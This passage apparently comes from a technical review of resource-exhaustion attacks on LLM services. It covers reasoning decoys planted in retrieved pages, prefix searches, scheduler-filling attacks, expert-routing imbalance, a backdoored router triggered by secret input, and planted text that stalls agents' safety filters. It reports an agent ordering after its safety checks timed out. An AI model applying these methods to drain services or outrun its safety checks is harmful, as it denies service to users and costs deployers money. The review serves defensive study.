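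Let R(q, z) be the number of reasoning tokens the model generates for question q with retrieved text z. The attacker looks for an altered text z* that maximizes the expected value of R(q, z*) while leaving the answer much the same, because worse answers would give users a reason to investigate.

Problems that are hard for people don't always make the best decoys. Kumar and colleagues measured the average number of reasoning tokens that three models, o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, used on several kinds of problem:

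| Problem | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | 21,080 |
| Markov decision processes (choosing actions step by step for the best long-run reward) | 14,932 |
| 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8,923 |
| Quantum problems | 1,464 |

They suggest that Sudoku takes so long because it has many small steps that the model can check, and the model returns to an earlier step each time it finds an error. If a model can't check whether a step is right, it is less likely to go back.

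The same decoy produces a different count on each run, so Kumar and colleagues treat the search like a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. They run each decoy several times and average the logarithms of the counts to reduce the influence of extreme runs. Another model then writes variants of the best decoys, which are tested in the same way. The attacker must also give the model a plausible reason to solve the decoy that barely affects the visible answer. Without a reason, models tended to ignore the decoy or mention it to the user.

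In one example, a user asked what year a human first landed on Mars. The model used 384 tokens to reply that nobody has when it was given an unaltered encyclopedia article. It gave the same answer when the article contained a decoy, but used 10,624 tokens, nearly 28 times as many. The difference would cost 41 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. Kumar and colleagues report a 13-fold increase on one set of factual questions and a 46-fold increase on another. Decoys in files read by coding assistants caused increases of up to 17-fold, and distracting details in images caused increases of up to 2.7-fold.

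Miao and colleagues found much smaller effects when they tried four versions of OverThink on their 7-billion-parameter model. Reasoning grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2 on school mathematics, and some versions shortened it on harder mathematics. The different tasks may explain part of this, since a mathematics question contains everything needed to answer it and the model doesn't need the planted text. Researchers who present a new attack also have little incentive to tune a rival's. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that three other methods had far less effect than their own.

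*CODE* (2026) makes a different criticism, that such injected prompts work only at the surface. Its attack instead plants contradictory material in the documents that a system searches, to make the model reason at length about the conflict. A contradiction may also be harder to filter out than a puzzle unrelated to the page.

### An opening phrase that prolongs the answer

Chatter Attack, which Miao and colleagues presented in November 2026, searches for a 20-token prefix that, placed before the question, makes the model begin its answer with one short phrase of self-doubt. The search optimises for that phrase instead of a long output. Reasoning models' normal output often includes doubts about earlier steps, so such a phrase fits it, and the text that follows tends to be long.

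*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) provides some independent support for targeting the opening of a model's answer. It reports that words signalling a long answer appear within the first 32 output tokens. Its method for slowing down robots uses these words to rank candidate attacks, which takes less computation than generating full answers.

Miao and colleagues score each prefix by three quantities, called losses, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

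- The initial doubt loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the answer begins with the chosen phrase.
- The inference attention loss concerns attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The loss falls as words such as "wait" and "however", and the tokens just after them, give more weight to the opening phrase. In failed attacks this weight was low late in the answer.
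- The global entropy loss falls as the model becomes less certain about each next token. Normally certainty rises as the model approaches its final answer.

The total loss is the first loss, plus ten times the second, plus the third. With the first loss alone, the 7-billion-weight model's answers averaged 8,088 tokens. Adding either of the other two raised the average to between 9,000 and 10,000. Using all three raised it to 13,346, so the opening phrase accounts for most of the effect.

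Miao and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the average length. Suppose that the model produces the opening phrase, which has M tokens, with probability P, that its chance of stopping at any later step is at most q, and that the cap is B. Then

average length ≥ P × [M + (1 − (1 − q)^(B − M)) / q]

With P = 0.9, M = 10, q = 1/10,000 and B = 16,384, the average is at least about 7,260 tokens. Under this formula, the attacker needs both a likely opening and a low chance of stopping afterwards. However, Miao and colleagues assume that more attention to the phrase makes stopping less likely, and that q holds at every step, so the bound explains why the three losses might work but doesn't guarantee that they will.

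The evidence that doubt itself matters is also thin. The phrase "I need to add a twist" was chosen partly because it had the lowest perplexity of eight candidates, at 82. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A candidate about thinking "again and again", which sounds at least as doubtful, scored 229. In the printed example, the question was about babysitting wages, but the model wrote about the nonsense words in the prefix, as if they described a cipher, until it reached the cap. Its output no longer dealt with the question at all, which is closer to drift than to overthinking.

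In the white-box search, the attacker calculates which token replacements should reduce the total loss, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats this 3,000 times. The black-box search uses Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the scores of untried prefixes from those of similar ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The attacker next tries the prefix with the highest sum of predicted score and twice the uncertainty, so that the search covers both promising and unexplored areas, and then refines it with small random changes. On school mathematics, the black-box search produced answers of 7,847 tokens, compared with 1,532 for random search.

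The black-box version still scores prefixes by the probabilities the model assigns to particular tokens. Popular services usually don't reveal these probabilities, so an attacker who sees only text would have to estimate them.

The headline increases of 31.5 and 18.5 times both come from one model on school mathematics. The next table gives the average output length in tokens for this and other cases, with output capped at 16,384 tokens.

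| Model and questions | No attack | White-box search | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion weights, school mathematics | 424 | 13,346 (31.5 times) | 7,847 (18.5 times) |
| Same model, harder mathematics | 1,271 | 9,578 (7.5 times) | 6,661 (5.2 times) |
| gpt-oss-20b, school mathematics | 253 | 1,980 (7.8 times) | 1,183 (4.7 times) |
| QwQ-32b, school mathematics | 991 | 3,298 (3.3 times) | 3,150 (3.2 times) |

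The white-box attack also reduced accuracy, from 99% to 70% in the first row and from 93% to 16% in the second, mainly because the model often reached the cap before giving an answer. A user would notice this much sooner than an OverThink decoy.

Prefixes made for smaller models had less effect on commercial services. They roughly doubled the length of answers from OpenAI's o3 on school mathematics and lengthened DeepSeek-R1's by only a quarter, within the margin of error. A new search against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, was more effective. Answers to school mathematics questions grew from 240 to 2,860 tokens, and output on three sets of difficult tasks grew about threefold. A large model can therefore still be vulnerable, but these increases were much smaller than 31.5 times.

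### A search that uses only the answer's length

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, assume a more restricted attacker. This attacker sees only the text of each answer and pays for every token during the search. A 100-token prompt for a large Llama model corresponds to more than 400,000 numbers inside the model, too many to adjust by trial and error. Li and colleagues instead search over 20 numbers:

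1. They draw sets of 20 numbers at random from a probability distribution.
2. A fixed random matrix expands each set into a full list of numbers for a 20-token prompt.
3. They replace each part of the list with the nearest real token in the vocabulary of a public model. This works because different models represent tokens in similar ways.
4. They send each prompt to the target and record the length of the answer.
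5. They shift the distribution towards the sets that produced the longest answers, and start again.

The search counts as successful if a prompt produces more than about 4,000 tokens, close to the limit of 4,096 in these tests. Li and colleagues allowed between 10,000 and 100,000 output tokens for each search. Ten thousand tokens is enough for two answers of maximum length, or fifty of 200 tokens. The search succeeded within that allowance on four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it cost about ten cents. The other four needed up to 100,000 tokens, which cost at most about 44 cents.

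These costs are very low, but 4,096 tokens is a modest target. Reasoning models can use far more than that on a difficult problem, so reaching 4,096 may be normal. Zhang and colleagues class ThinkTrap as overthinking, although its subtitle uses the phrase "infinite thinking". A test that stops at 4,096 tokens can't show which description is right.

Li and colleagues then attacked their own service, which ran an 8-billion-parameter model with a cap of 32,768 tokens on four older consumer graphics cards (Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti). They sent 100 prepared prompts at ten per minute. At first, each prompt added about four minutes of computation, so work arrived about 40 times faster than the server could have finished it one request at a time. Memory use on the busiest card rose from less than four gigabytes to eight, and many requests failed or timed out after the 80th prompt.

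The abstract reports a more dramatic result, with throughput falling to 1% of normal. It is hard to tell which test produced this figure, because the introduction describes a server with 16 Ascend chips and only five requests a minute.

The results with lower caps suggest that the server was very small. Limiting answers to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and even with a limit of 256 the service slowed markedly. Only a limit of 128 kept it stable. Ten 256-token answers a minute come to only 43 tokens per second. Ten legitimate requests a minute with the average length in Nixon and colleagues' data, 410 tokens, would come to 68, so they should have overloaded the server too. The test shows that long answers can exhaust a small server, but it is weak evidence about a commercial one. Miao and colleagues measured a drop from about 80 tokens per second to below 60 on a better-equipped machine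 when one request in ten carried a Chatter Attack prefix.

Li and colleagues also tested whether attackers can reuse a prompt made for one model on others. Prompts made for the 8-billion-weight model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models. They worked much better on models from other families that had the same DeepSeek training. The weakness therefore seems to come from the later stage of training, in which a model learns how to answer, rather than from the Llama design.

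### The over-generation factor

The tests so far use different models, questions and caps, which makes them hard to compare. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, propose a common measure:

over-generation factor = output tokens / context window

The context window is the amount of text a model is designed to handle at once. A factor of 2 means the output was twice as long as the window. Stalls, which are answers that reach the cap without an end-of-sequence token, are also counted.

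Their first method, EOGen, imitates evolution. It starts with 20 prompts of three to seven tokens, all English words or parts that spell one. It keeps the better half, combines and alters them to make new prompts, and repeats this for 500 generations, or about 10,000 queries. The score for a prompt with ℓ tokens and an output of L tokens is

score = L − 2ℓ − 5 × (B − i)

Here B is the cap and i is the position of the end-of-sequence token. The last term penalises stopping early and applies only if the model stops by itself.

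On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, EOGen's prompts reached an average factor of 1.39, and a quarter of the answers were at least twice as long as the context window. Random short strings of words averaged 0.51. EOGen did little better than random words on Llama-2-7B (0.47 against 0.42) and no better on DeepSeek-Coder (0.49 against 0.50). Manu and colleagues write that EOGen beat every alternative on all the models, but their own figures for DeepSeek-Coder contradict this.

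The second method, RL-GOAL, trains a small neural network to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens and rewards it when the target model produces long output. Manu and colleagues trained the network only against Llama-2-7B, then ran it 1,000 times against each of four models with a cap of 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Average factor, no prefix | Average factor, RL-GOAL | Stalls, no prefix | Stalls, RL-GOAL |
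|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RL-GOAL worked better on Phi-3 than on the model it had trained against, so some prefixes transfer to other models, unlike most of Li and colleagues' prompts. Training a model for conversation does not reliably protect it. Llama-2-13B-chat was the most resistant model, but Phi-3, which is also trained to follow instructions, was the least resistant.

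Part of the increase doesn't depend on learning. When Manu and colleagues replaced the trained network with one that chose tokens at random, the factor on Llama-2-7B was still 0.91, two and a half times the figure without a prefix. A model may write at length after nonsense text because nothing in the text indicates what a complete answer would be.

The factor also works poorly for comparing models of different generations. Phi-3's average of 2.70 corresponds to about 11,000 tokens, because its window holds only 4,096. A current model with a window of a million tokens could write 128,000 tokens, more than eleven times as many, and score 0.13. The number of tokens is more informative for the person who pays. Manu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly small, open models with fewer than 30 billion weights.

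### Whether an attacker needs a special prompt

Every multiple reported in these papers depends on the output cap and the length of ordinary answers. Under Miao and colleagues' cap of 16,384 tokens, a 424-token answer can grow to at most 38.7 times its length, and a 1,271-token answer to at most 12.9 times. Easy questions therefore produce the largest multiples, because their ordinary answers are short. The cap also limits the resources each response can use, whatever the prompt.

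An attacker who sends the requests cares about the total number of tokens, not the multiple by which the output grows, and can get many tokens without any search. DeepSeek-R1 used 17,092 reasoning tokens on Kumar and colleagues' Sudoku puzzles, more than Chatter Attack averaged in any of its tests on smaller models. Miao and colleagues also tried a plain instruction to be exhaustive. On QwQ-32b, it lengthened answers to school mathematics questions from 991 to 2,634 tokens, 80% of the 3,298 tokens that their white-box attack reached.

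Even without an attack, answers to the same prompt vary so widely in length that a threefold increase on a commercial service would not make any single answer look unusual, but an average increase of that size over many requests would matter.

Finding a prompt costs far more with some methods than with others. ThinkTrap needs at most 100,000 tokens. EOGen makes 10,000 queries, which would produce 20 million tokens if each returned 2,000. Those tokens would cost $800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. An attacker can spread this cost over many requests by reusing the prompt, but only until the provider changes the model. An attacker who buys access directly also pays for the long answers.

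OverThink avoids most of these objections. The attacker doesn't choose the question, so they can't simply ask for a Sudoku solution, and the damage comes from other people's requests. One edited page can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it, without further work by the attacker. The main limits are that the right users' assistants must retrieve the page and the model must work on the decoy. If the assistant also uses tools, the extra work can continue over several steps.

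### Comparison with algorithmic complexity attacks

Kumar and colleagues took inspiration from algorithmic complexity attacks, such as Crosby and Wallach's attack using colliding hash-table keys. In both kinds of attack, a small, unusual input causes far more work than a typical one. They differ mainly in what determines when the work ends.

Anyone who reads a hash table's code can calculate its worst case, and the same keys cause the same amount of work every time. In an LLM service, the code fixes only the maximum output length. Where the output stops below that limit depends on patterns the model learned in training and on the random choice of each token. RL-GOAL's average factor of 2.70 on Phi-3 had a standard deviation of 1.43, and Li and colleagues' prompts sometimes fell short of 4,096 tokens even on the model they were made for. An attacker therefore has to run a prompt many times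 to learn its average effect, and a defender can't prove that no worse prompt exists.

Studies disagree about how randomness affects the length of answers. Li and colleagues found that answers grew longer at higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random. Miao and colleagues found the reverse, with an average of 14,984 tokens at a temperature of 0.2 and 8,356 at 1.0. Both findings can be right, because more randomness can make the end-of-sequence token less likely but can also get a model out of a loop. Randomness doesn't protect a model the way universal hashing protects a hash table, because an attacker can prepare a Chatter Attack prefix without knowing which tokens the model will draw. At a temperature of 1.0, the prefix still made answers about 20 times their ordinary length.

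Colliding keys make the work grow faster than the size of the input, whereas lengthening the Chatter Attack prefix from 20 to 30 tokens raised the average output by only 6%, because many answers were already near the output cap.

Comparisons between colliding keys are wasted work, so programmers could remove them without changing the program's results. Long reasoning is sometimes the only way to reach a correct answer, and whether it is wasted can't be judged from its length alone. In this respect, over-generation is closer to the encryption handshake, which Crosby and Wallach distinguished from their own attacks because its expensive computation is part of the service.

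## Attacks on the server that many users share

A prompt that makes a model write 16,000 useless tokens costs somebody money, but it denies service to other users only if they have to wait longer. That depends on how the server divides its time and memory among requests.

### When a long answer delays other people

*Clairvoyant* (2026) describes how, on a server that handles one request at a time, a short request that arrives during a long answer must wait for that answer to finish. This is called head-of-line blocking. Continuous batching mostly prevents it, because a new request can join the batch after any pass through the model.

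Wang and colleagues measured how much protection this gives. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one Nvidia L40S GPU with 16 places in the batch. Between half and three-quarters of the requests were hostile and used LoopLLM, an attack that traps a model in repetition. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and the time between tokens rose by about 7%. For a batch with B places, they derive this limit on the average delay that one hostile request adds to another user's first token:

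added wait ≤ prefill time of the hostile request / B

With 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds. The formula assumes that the server has spare memory and some spare places, and it doesn't include the length of the hostile answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed only to lengthen output mostly slow down the attacker's own requests, which is a good argument about delay but not about cost.

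Long requests can slow a batch more than this test suggests. *AlignedServe* (2026) reports that a pass over 64 short requests took 13.5 milliseconds. Replacing one of them with a request with a 4,096-token prompt raised this to 18.3 milliseconds, and replacing four raised it to 21.7, 61% above the original time. Long inputs can also delay the first token of other users' answers. *VelServe* (2026) found that when a server takes requests in order of arrival, short ones spend most of their wait behind other users' prefills, even without an attacker. Many servers now split long prefills into chunks and continue generating other users' answers between chunks. This shortens pauses in those answers but doesn't free any memory.

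### How the scheduler hands out memory

Before each pass, the serving program's scheduler selects which requests to run. In vLLM, it keeps a waiting queue of new arrivals and a running queue of requests in the current batch. It divides the KV cache into blocks that typically hold 16 tokens each, according to the blog post *vLLM V1 Scheduling and Memory Management* (2025).

Older serving programs reserved memory for the longest possible answer as soon as they admitted a request. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, found that as little as 20.4% of the cache memory in such systems held useful data. vLLM adds blocks of memory only as a text grows, so many more requests fit. But the server then admits requests without knowing whether they will all have room to finish.

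In simplified form, the scheduler works as follows:

1. It gives a new block to each running request whose last block is full.
2. If no block is free, it evicts the request it admitted most recently, takes back all of that request's blocks and puts it at the front of the waiting queue.
3. It then admits waiting requests in order, as long as there are enough free blocks for the next one. It stops at the first request that doesn't fit, even if a smaller one further back would.

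The third rule is meant to be fair. If small requests could always go first, a large one might never start.

When the server evicts a request, it discards the KV cache but keeps the text. By default, it recomputes the cache later instead of moving a copy to main memory, according to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide. Recomputing takes only a prefill, so it is quicker than generating the answer again. With Ramani and Tantawi's constants, it takes about 0.13 seconds for an ordinary request that was almost finished, compared with about three seconds for the original work. A single eviction therefore wastes little computing time, and the damage comes from repeated evictions and the wait for enough free blocks.

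### A worked example with ten blocks

Suppose a server has ten blocks. It is generating long answers to an attacker's requests A and B, which hold three blocks each. Request C, from an honest user, arrived after them and holds two. Requests D and E, also from honest users, are waiting. D is first in line and needs four blocks, and E needs one. Each running request fills a block every 16 passes, and A reaches the output cap after 64 passes.

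| Passes | Running (blocks held) | Free blocks | Waiting, in order (blocks needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A (3), B (3), C (2) | 2 | D (4), E (1) |
| 16 | A (4), B (4) | 2 | C (3), D (4), E (1) |
| 32 | A (5), B (5) | 0 | C (3), D (4), E (1) |
| 48 | A (6) | 4 | B (6), C (3), D (4), E (1) |
| 64 | B (6), C (3) | 1 | D (4), E (1) |

At the start, E would fit but has to wait behind D. After 16 passes, A and B take the last two free blocks. C then needs a third block, so the scheduler evicts it, although it is the smallest of the three running requests. After 48 passes, the scheduler evicts B, one of the attacker's requests. B goes to the front of the queue and needs six blocks, so four blocks stay empty while three honest users wait. When A finishes, B and C return, but D still doesn't fit, so E keeps waiting behind it. E needs only one block, and at least one is free in four of the five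 rows.

A real server has far more blocks. The H100 from the earlier examples has room for about 500,000 tokens, or 31,000 blocks, once the 8-billion-weight model is loaded. About 60 answers of 8,000 tokens would fill that space, or fewer if honest users had already taken most of it.

### Fill and Squeeze

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues built an attack on this scheduling process, called Fill and Squeeze. In the fill stage, the attacker requests long answers until the cache is nearly full and new requests start to queue. In the squeeze stage, the attacker adds shorter requests that repeatedly push the server over the limit, so that it keeps evicting and recomputing other users' work. The attacker pauses when the cache is already full, because the server evicts the newest requests first, and those may be the attacker's own.

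The attacker can't see the cache but can estimate how full it is from the time between tokens, which rises as the GPU reads more stored text. With 16 requests at once, cache use explained 98% of the variation in this time. The attacker makes the estimate with a small statistical model, trained in advance on a rented copy of the same system. The model put cache use in the correct one of ten ranges 87% of the time.

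The main tests used vLLM's default settings and three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. Each cell in the next table gives honest users' average wait for the first token, the average time per later token and the attacker's cost per run. Engorgio and ExtendAttack are both designed to lengthen answers without regard to the scheduler, and ExtendAttack does so by giving the model many trivial decoding tasks.

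| Model | No attack | Engorgio | ExtendAttack alone | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary text | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s, 35 ms | 0.12 s, 48 ms, $1.18 | 0.85 s, 80 ms, $0.92 | 11.05 s, 194 ms, $0.75 | 35.95 s, 182 ms, $0.42 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s, 68 ms | 0.13 s, 68 ms, $0.83 | 10.55 s, 164 ms, $0.68 | 97.83 s, 244 ms, $0.67 | 104.50 s, 159 ms, $0.46 |
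| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion weights | 0.08 s, 38 ms | 0.10 s, 49 ms, $1.17 | 13.29 s, 189 ms, $0.85 | 5.31 s, 90 ms, $0.95 | 16.08 s, 158 ms, $0.86 |

If the deployer had promised a first word within two seconds, the average delay in every Fill and Squeeze result in the table would count as denial of service. The delays were very uneven. On Qwen3-8B with ordinary text, the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more, which accounts for at least four of the 11 seconds in the average.

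The table gives less support to the claim that long outputs alone do no harm. ExtendAttack does not take the scheduler into account, yet it delayed the first token by more than ten seconds on two of the three models. On the DeepSeek model, it did more damage at a lower cost than the version of Fill and Squeeze that uses ordinary text. Enough long answers to fill the cache will delay other users, whether or not the attacker knows how full the cache is.

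Engorgio's failure is also weak evidence. At the paper's example price of $1.50 per million output tokens, $1.18 over 4,613 requests buys an average of at most about 170 output tokens per request, so its prompts can't have produced long answers in this test.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence for the scheduling method in a test on Qwen3-8B that removed one part of the attack at a time. The full attack delayed the first token by 12.1 seconds on average and cost $0.74. Long requests alone delayed it by 3.6 seconds and cost $0.81, although they led to 854 evictions, compared with 268 in the full attack. Short requests alone never filled the cache and had no effect. Without the pauses, the delay was only 0.8 seconds.

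SGLang, another widely used serving program, limits overbooking by reserving memory for up to 4,096 future tokens per admitted request. It therefore stops admitting requests sooner, sometimes while much of the memory is still empty. This made simple flooding more effective. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM delayed the first token by 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. A scheduler that can't predict the length of answers risks either admitting too many requests or leaving memory unused.

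### What the attack assumes about the provider

Wang and colleagues assume that all customers share one pool of cache memory with no per-customer quotas, and that the scheduler admits requests strictly in order and evicts the newest first. The attacker must also be able to time individual tokens. If the provider sends output in larger batches, the attacker can't do this and is left with a less efficient version of the attack.

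The size of the deployment matters at least as much. The main tests used a single GPU. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over more GPUs and kept the attack at the same strength, delays were much shorter with four GPUs than with two, and the attack was ineffective with eight. Large providers also run many copies of a model and distribute requests among them. Filling one copy out of a hundred would delay only about 1% of requests, and fewer if the system sent new requests to the least busy copy.

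Wang and colleagues observed a commercial service but didn't attack it. The service ran a model with 235 billion weights on servers with eight GPUs each. Their method of estimating cache use was 77% accurate with one copy of the model and 68% with two. The cache was never more than 63% full during the test with two copies, so that test doesn't show whether an attacker could have filled it.

A busy service has less free memory, so it is easier to attack. In tests that imitated real traffic patterns, attacks at busy times cost about 40% less. An attacker could therefore wait for a popular product launch, when legitimate users' requests would fill most of the memory.

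### Comparison with a SYN flood

A full KV cache resembles the full connection table in a SYN flood. In both cases, unfinished work fills limited memory, and the server turns away new requests even though it has spare computing power. The attacker only has to replace each request as it ends, which took 1.7 packets per second in the earlier SYN flood example.

A similar estimate for the H100 has to account for each request occupying more places as its answer grows. If the attacker's requests produce 8,000-token answers and start at different times, each holds about 4,000 tokens on average, so 125 simultaneous requests fill all 500,000 places. With Ramani and Tantawi's constants, each pass takes 37 milliseconds and each answer about five minutes, so the attacker must start about 25 requests a minute, which is also very few. But those requests generate about 3,400 tokens per second, which cost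 about $18 an hour for each GPU at $1.50 per million tokens. A SYN flooder pays almost nothing and can use a false address, whereas a paying API customer has an account that the provider can block.

SYN cookies work because everything the server needs to store fits in a 32-bit number that the client sends back. The KV cache of an ordinary request takes up 0.8 gigabytes, and the GPU needs it for every token. Sending it to the user and back each time would take far longer than generating the token.

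The server can keep about 25 kilobytes of text in place of the cache and recompute the cache from it, as it already does after an eviction. But a server that kept only the text between passes would have to recompute the cache for every new token, and an ordinary answer of 410 tokens would then take about 53 seconds instead of three. That would replace a shortage of memory with a much worse shortage of computing time. Moving caches to ordinary memory provides more room, but that memory is also finite and the connection to it is slow.

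A SYN cookie also proves that the client can receive packets at the address it gives. This does not help against Fill and Squeeze, because the attacker is a real customer waiting for an answer.

### Uneven expert routing

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts of each layer consist of sub-networks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few experts, which saves computing power. Providers often place the experts on different GPUs. All the GPUs must finish a layer before any can start the next, so each layer takes as long as the busiest GPU needs.

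Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, exploit this with highly repetitive input. Ordinary text is varied enough to spread the work fairly evenly, but very similar tokens tend to go to the same experts. If each token uses k experts, there are D GPUs and each GPU holds E experts, the busiest GPU can have at most this many times its fair share of the work:

maximum imbalance = min(k, E) / (k / D)

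Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. With one expert on each of eight GPUs, the busiest GPU can get at most 1 / (2/8) = 4 times the work it would get under an even split. Qwen3-30B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. On eight GPUs, those eight experts could all be on the same GPU, which would then do 8 times its even share and leave the other seven idle.

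The measured delays were smaller. The next table shows how many times longer the first token took when half or all of the text in a batch was hostile. A fully hostile batch contains no honest users, but it delays those in the queue behind it.

| Model | GPUs | Half hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 1.61 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
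| Qwen3-30B | 32 | 1.53 | 2.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 1.07 | 1.22 |

The attacker can't choose which experts receive the tokens, and if those experts are on different GPUs, the work remains partly balanced. Imbalance also slows only the expert parts of each layer. Spreading a model over more GPUs made this attack stronger, whereas it weakened Fill and Squeeze.

Huang and colleagues also sent 100 repetitive and 100 normal prompts to each of eight commercial services, with output limited to one token. The repetitive prompts took about 2 to 7 times as long on average. These delays are to the attacker's own requests, however, and routing may not explain all of them. On Mixtral-8x7B, the average rose from 5.3 to 25.8 seconds, a factor of 4.9, above the theoretical maximum of 4. The statistical range for that factor extended down to 3.1, so chance could account for the excess.

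Providers can move experts between GPUs to even out the load, but DeepSeek's tool for this does so only about every ten minutes. Huang and colleagues simulated an arrangement that kept the experts most likely to receive repetitive text on separate GPUs. It reduced their measure of concentration by 36.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 GPUs, but it couldn't help Llama-4-Scout, which uses only one of these experts per token.

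An attacker who can tamper with the model can choose which experts process the input. In *Trigger the Straggler*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered routers so that a secret trigger in the input sent 92% to 96% of token assignments to experts on one GPU, while routing for other inputs stayed close to normal. The attack works only if the provider installs the altered model. Neither routing attack needs a long answer, so a monitor that checks only for unusually long output would miss both.

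### Safety filters that become the bottleneck

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over several steps, with tools such as a web browser. Many agents have a safety filter, often a second LLM, that checks each action before the agent takes it. A slow filter delays the agent and may also delay other agents that share the filter.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, plant text in web pages or documents to make the filter reason at great length. Unrelated puzzles hardly work, because the filter treats them as material to inspect instead of problems to solve. The OverThink attack, for example, lengthened the reasoning of a filter based on Claude 3.5 Haiku by only 15%. Text that resembles the filter's safety checklist made the same filter's reasoning 27.7 times as long, because the model treated the extra items as part of its task. Across eight models,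 the increase ranged from about 13 to 63 times. Several of these models were old when the paper appeared, so the figures may not apply to current filters.

In one test, four agents shared a filter that handled one check at a time. One agent's hostile document occupied the filter for more than 12 minutes. The others waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work. This is ordinary head-of-line blocking, and a filter that processed checks in batches should be much less affected. The longest check took 148 times as long as normal, but hostile messages between agents caused only an eightfold increase on average.

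A time limit protects the filter but forces the operator to decide what happens to an unchecked action. Zhou and colleagues tried both options with a shopping agent on ten tasks:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 0 |
| Attack, action allowed after 30 seconds | 6 | 17 |
| Attack, action blocked after 30 seconds | 3 | 34 |

Ten tasks are too few to draw much of a conclusion about completion rates, but the timeouts caused problems under both settings. When the system allowed unchecked actions, the agent entered payment details and placed an order even though ten checks had timed out. When the system blocked unchecked actions, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, so the attacker still denied service. Crosby and Wallach's attack on the network monitor Bro posed the same danger.

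Zhou and colleagues argue that a more capable filter makes the attack worse because it follows the planted checklist more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the shopping test, hostile text increased token use 39-fold for GPT-4o mini, the weaker model, but only 4.5-fold for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Part of the difference may be that a reasoning model already writes at length without an attack, so the same number of extra tokens is a smaller multiple.

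## What denial of wallet means when tokens are billed

An attacker who fills a server's memory makes other users wait, but the delay ends soon after the attack does. Where a provider charges per token, an attack can also leave the deployer with a large bill, even if every user still gets a quick answer. Kelly and colleagues defined this kind of attack, denial of wallet, for serverless functions. OWASP applies the term to AI services that charge for each use, and warns of "unsustainable financial burdens on the provider". Under per-token billing, however, the provider earns money from the extra tokens, and the deployer who pays for them risks financial ruin.

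### Whether a forced bill is a denial of service

The case for classing a forced bill as denial of service resembles the earlier one for slow answers, with money in place of GPU time:

1. A service built on a per-token API runs only while somebody pays for the tokens.
2. The money available for them is finite.
3. The attacker's requests use it up.
4. The service therefore stops, and legitimate users lose it.

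The third step often fails. A large company that pays an extra $50,000 and keeps its chatbot running has lost money, but nobody who wanted to use the chatbot went without it. Under Yu and Gligor's definition, which depends only on how long users wait, no denial has occurred. If losing whatever else the money would have bought counted as a denial, every theft would be a denial of service.

This objection is right about the large company but doesn't hold for everyone. Let S be the most a deployer will spend in a 30-day month, L the daily cost of legitimate use and A the daily cost of the attack. Then

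days until the money runs out = S / (L + A)

If the result is less than 30, users lose the service for the rest of the month. If it is more, the deployer only loses money. As with a delay, the attack caused the outage only if S would have covered legitimate use alone. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes both outcomes for agents. An attack can use up a session's budget and interrupt the task, but if the session has no budget, the cost keeps growing.

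S may be a cap the deployer has set or credit it bought in advance. It may also be a decision made in alarm, as when a startup with no cap sees its bill and switches off the chatbot. The startup has then lost the service too, although no system cut it off.

### The same requests at 300 and at 30,000 tokens

Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 100,000 requests a month, each with 500 input tokens, and runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

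| Output per request | Input charge | Output charge | Total per request | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | $0.004 | $0.012 | $0.016 | $1,600 |
| 30,000 tokens | $0.004 | $1.20 | $1.204 | $120,400 |

The output is 100 times as long, but the bill is only 75 times as high because the input charge stays the same. An answer of 30,000 tokens is realistic, since Kumar and colleagues' Sudoku puzzles led to answers fairly close to that length.

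An attacker would rarely send all the requests, but even a small share can raise the bill sharply. If the shop's customers behave normally and an attacker adds 1,000 long requests, traffic rises by 1% and the bill by 75%. A monitor that counts only requests would show almost nothing unusual.

### How a spending cap turns a loss into an outage

Suppose the attacker sends 2,500 long requests a day, which cost $3,010, while normal use costs about $53. The attack starts on the first day of the month, and requests arrive at a steady rate. The next table compares a chatbot with no spending cap, one capped at $3,000 a month and one capped at $100 a day.

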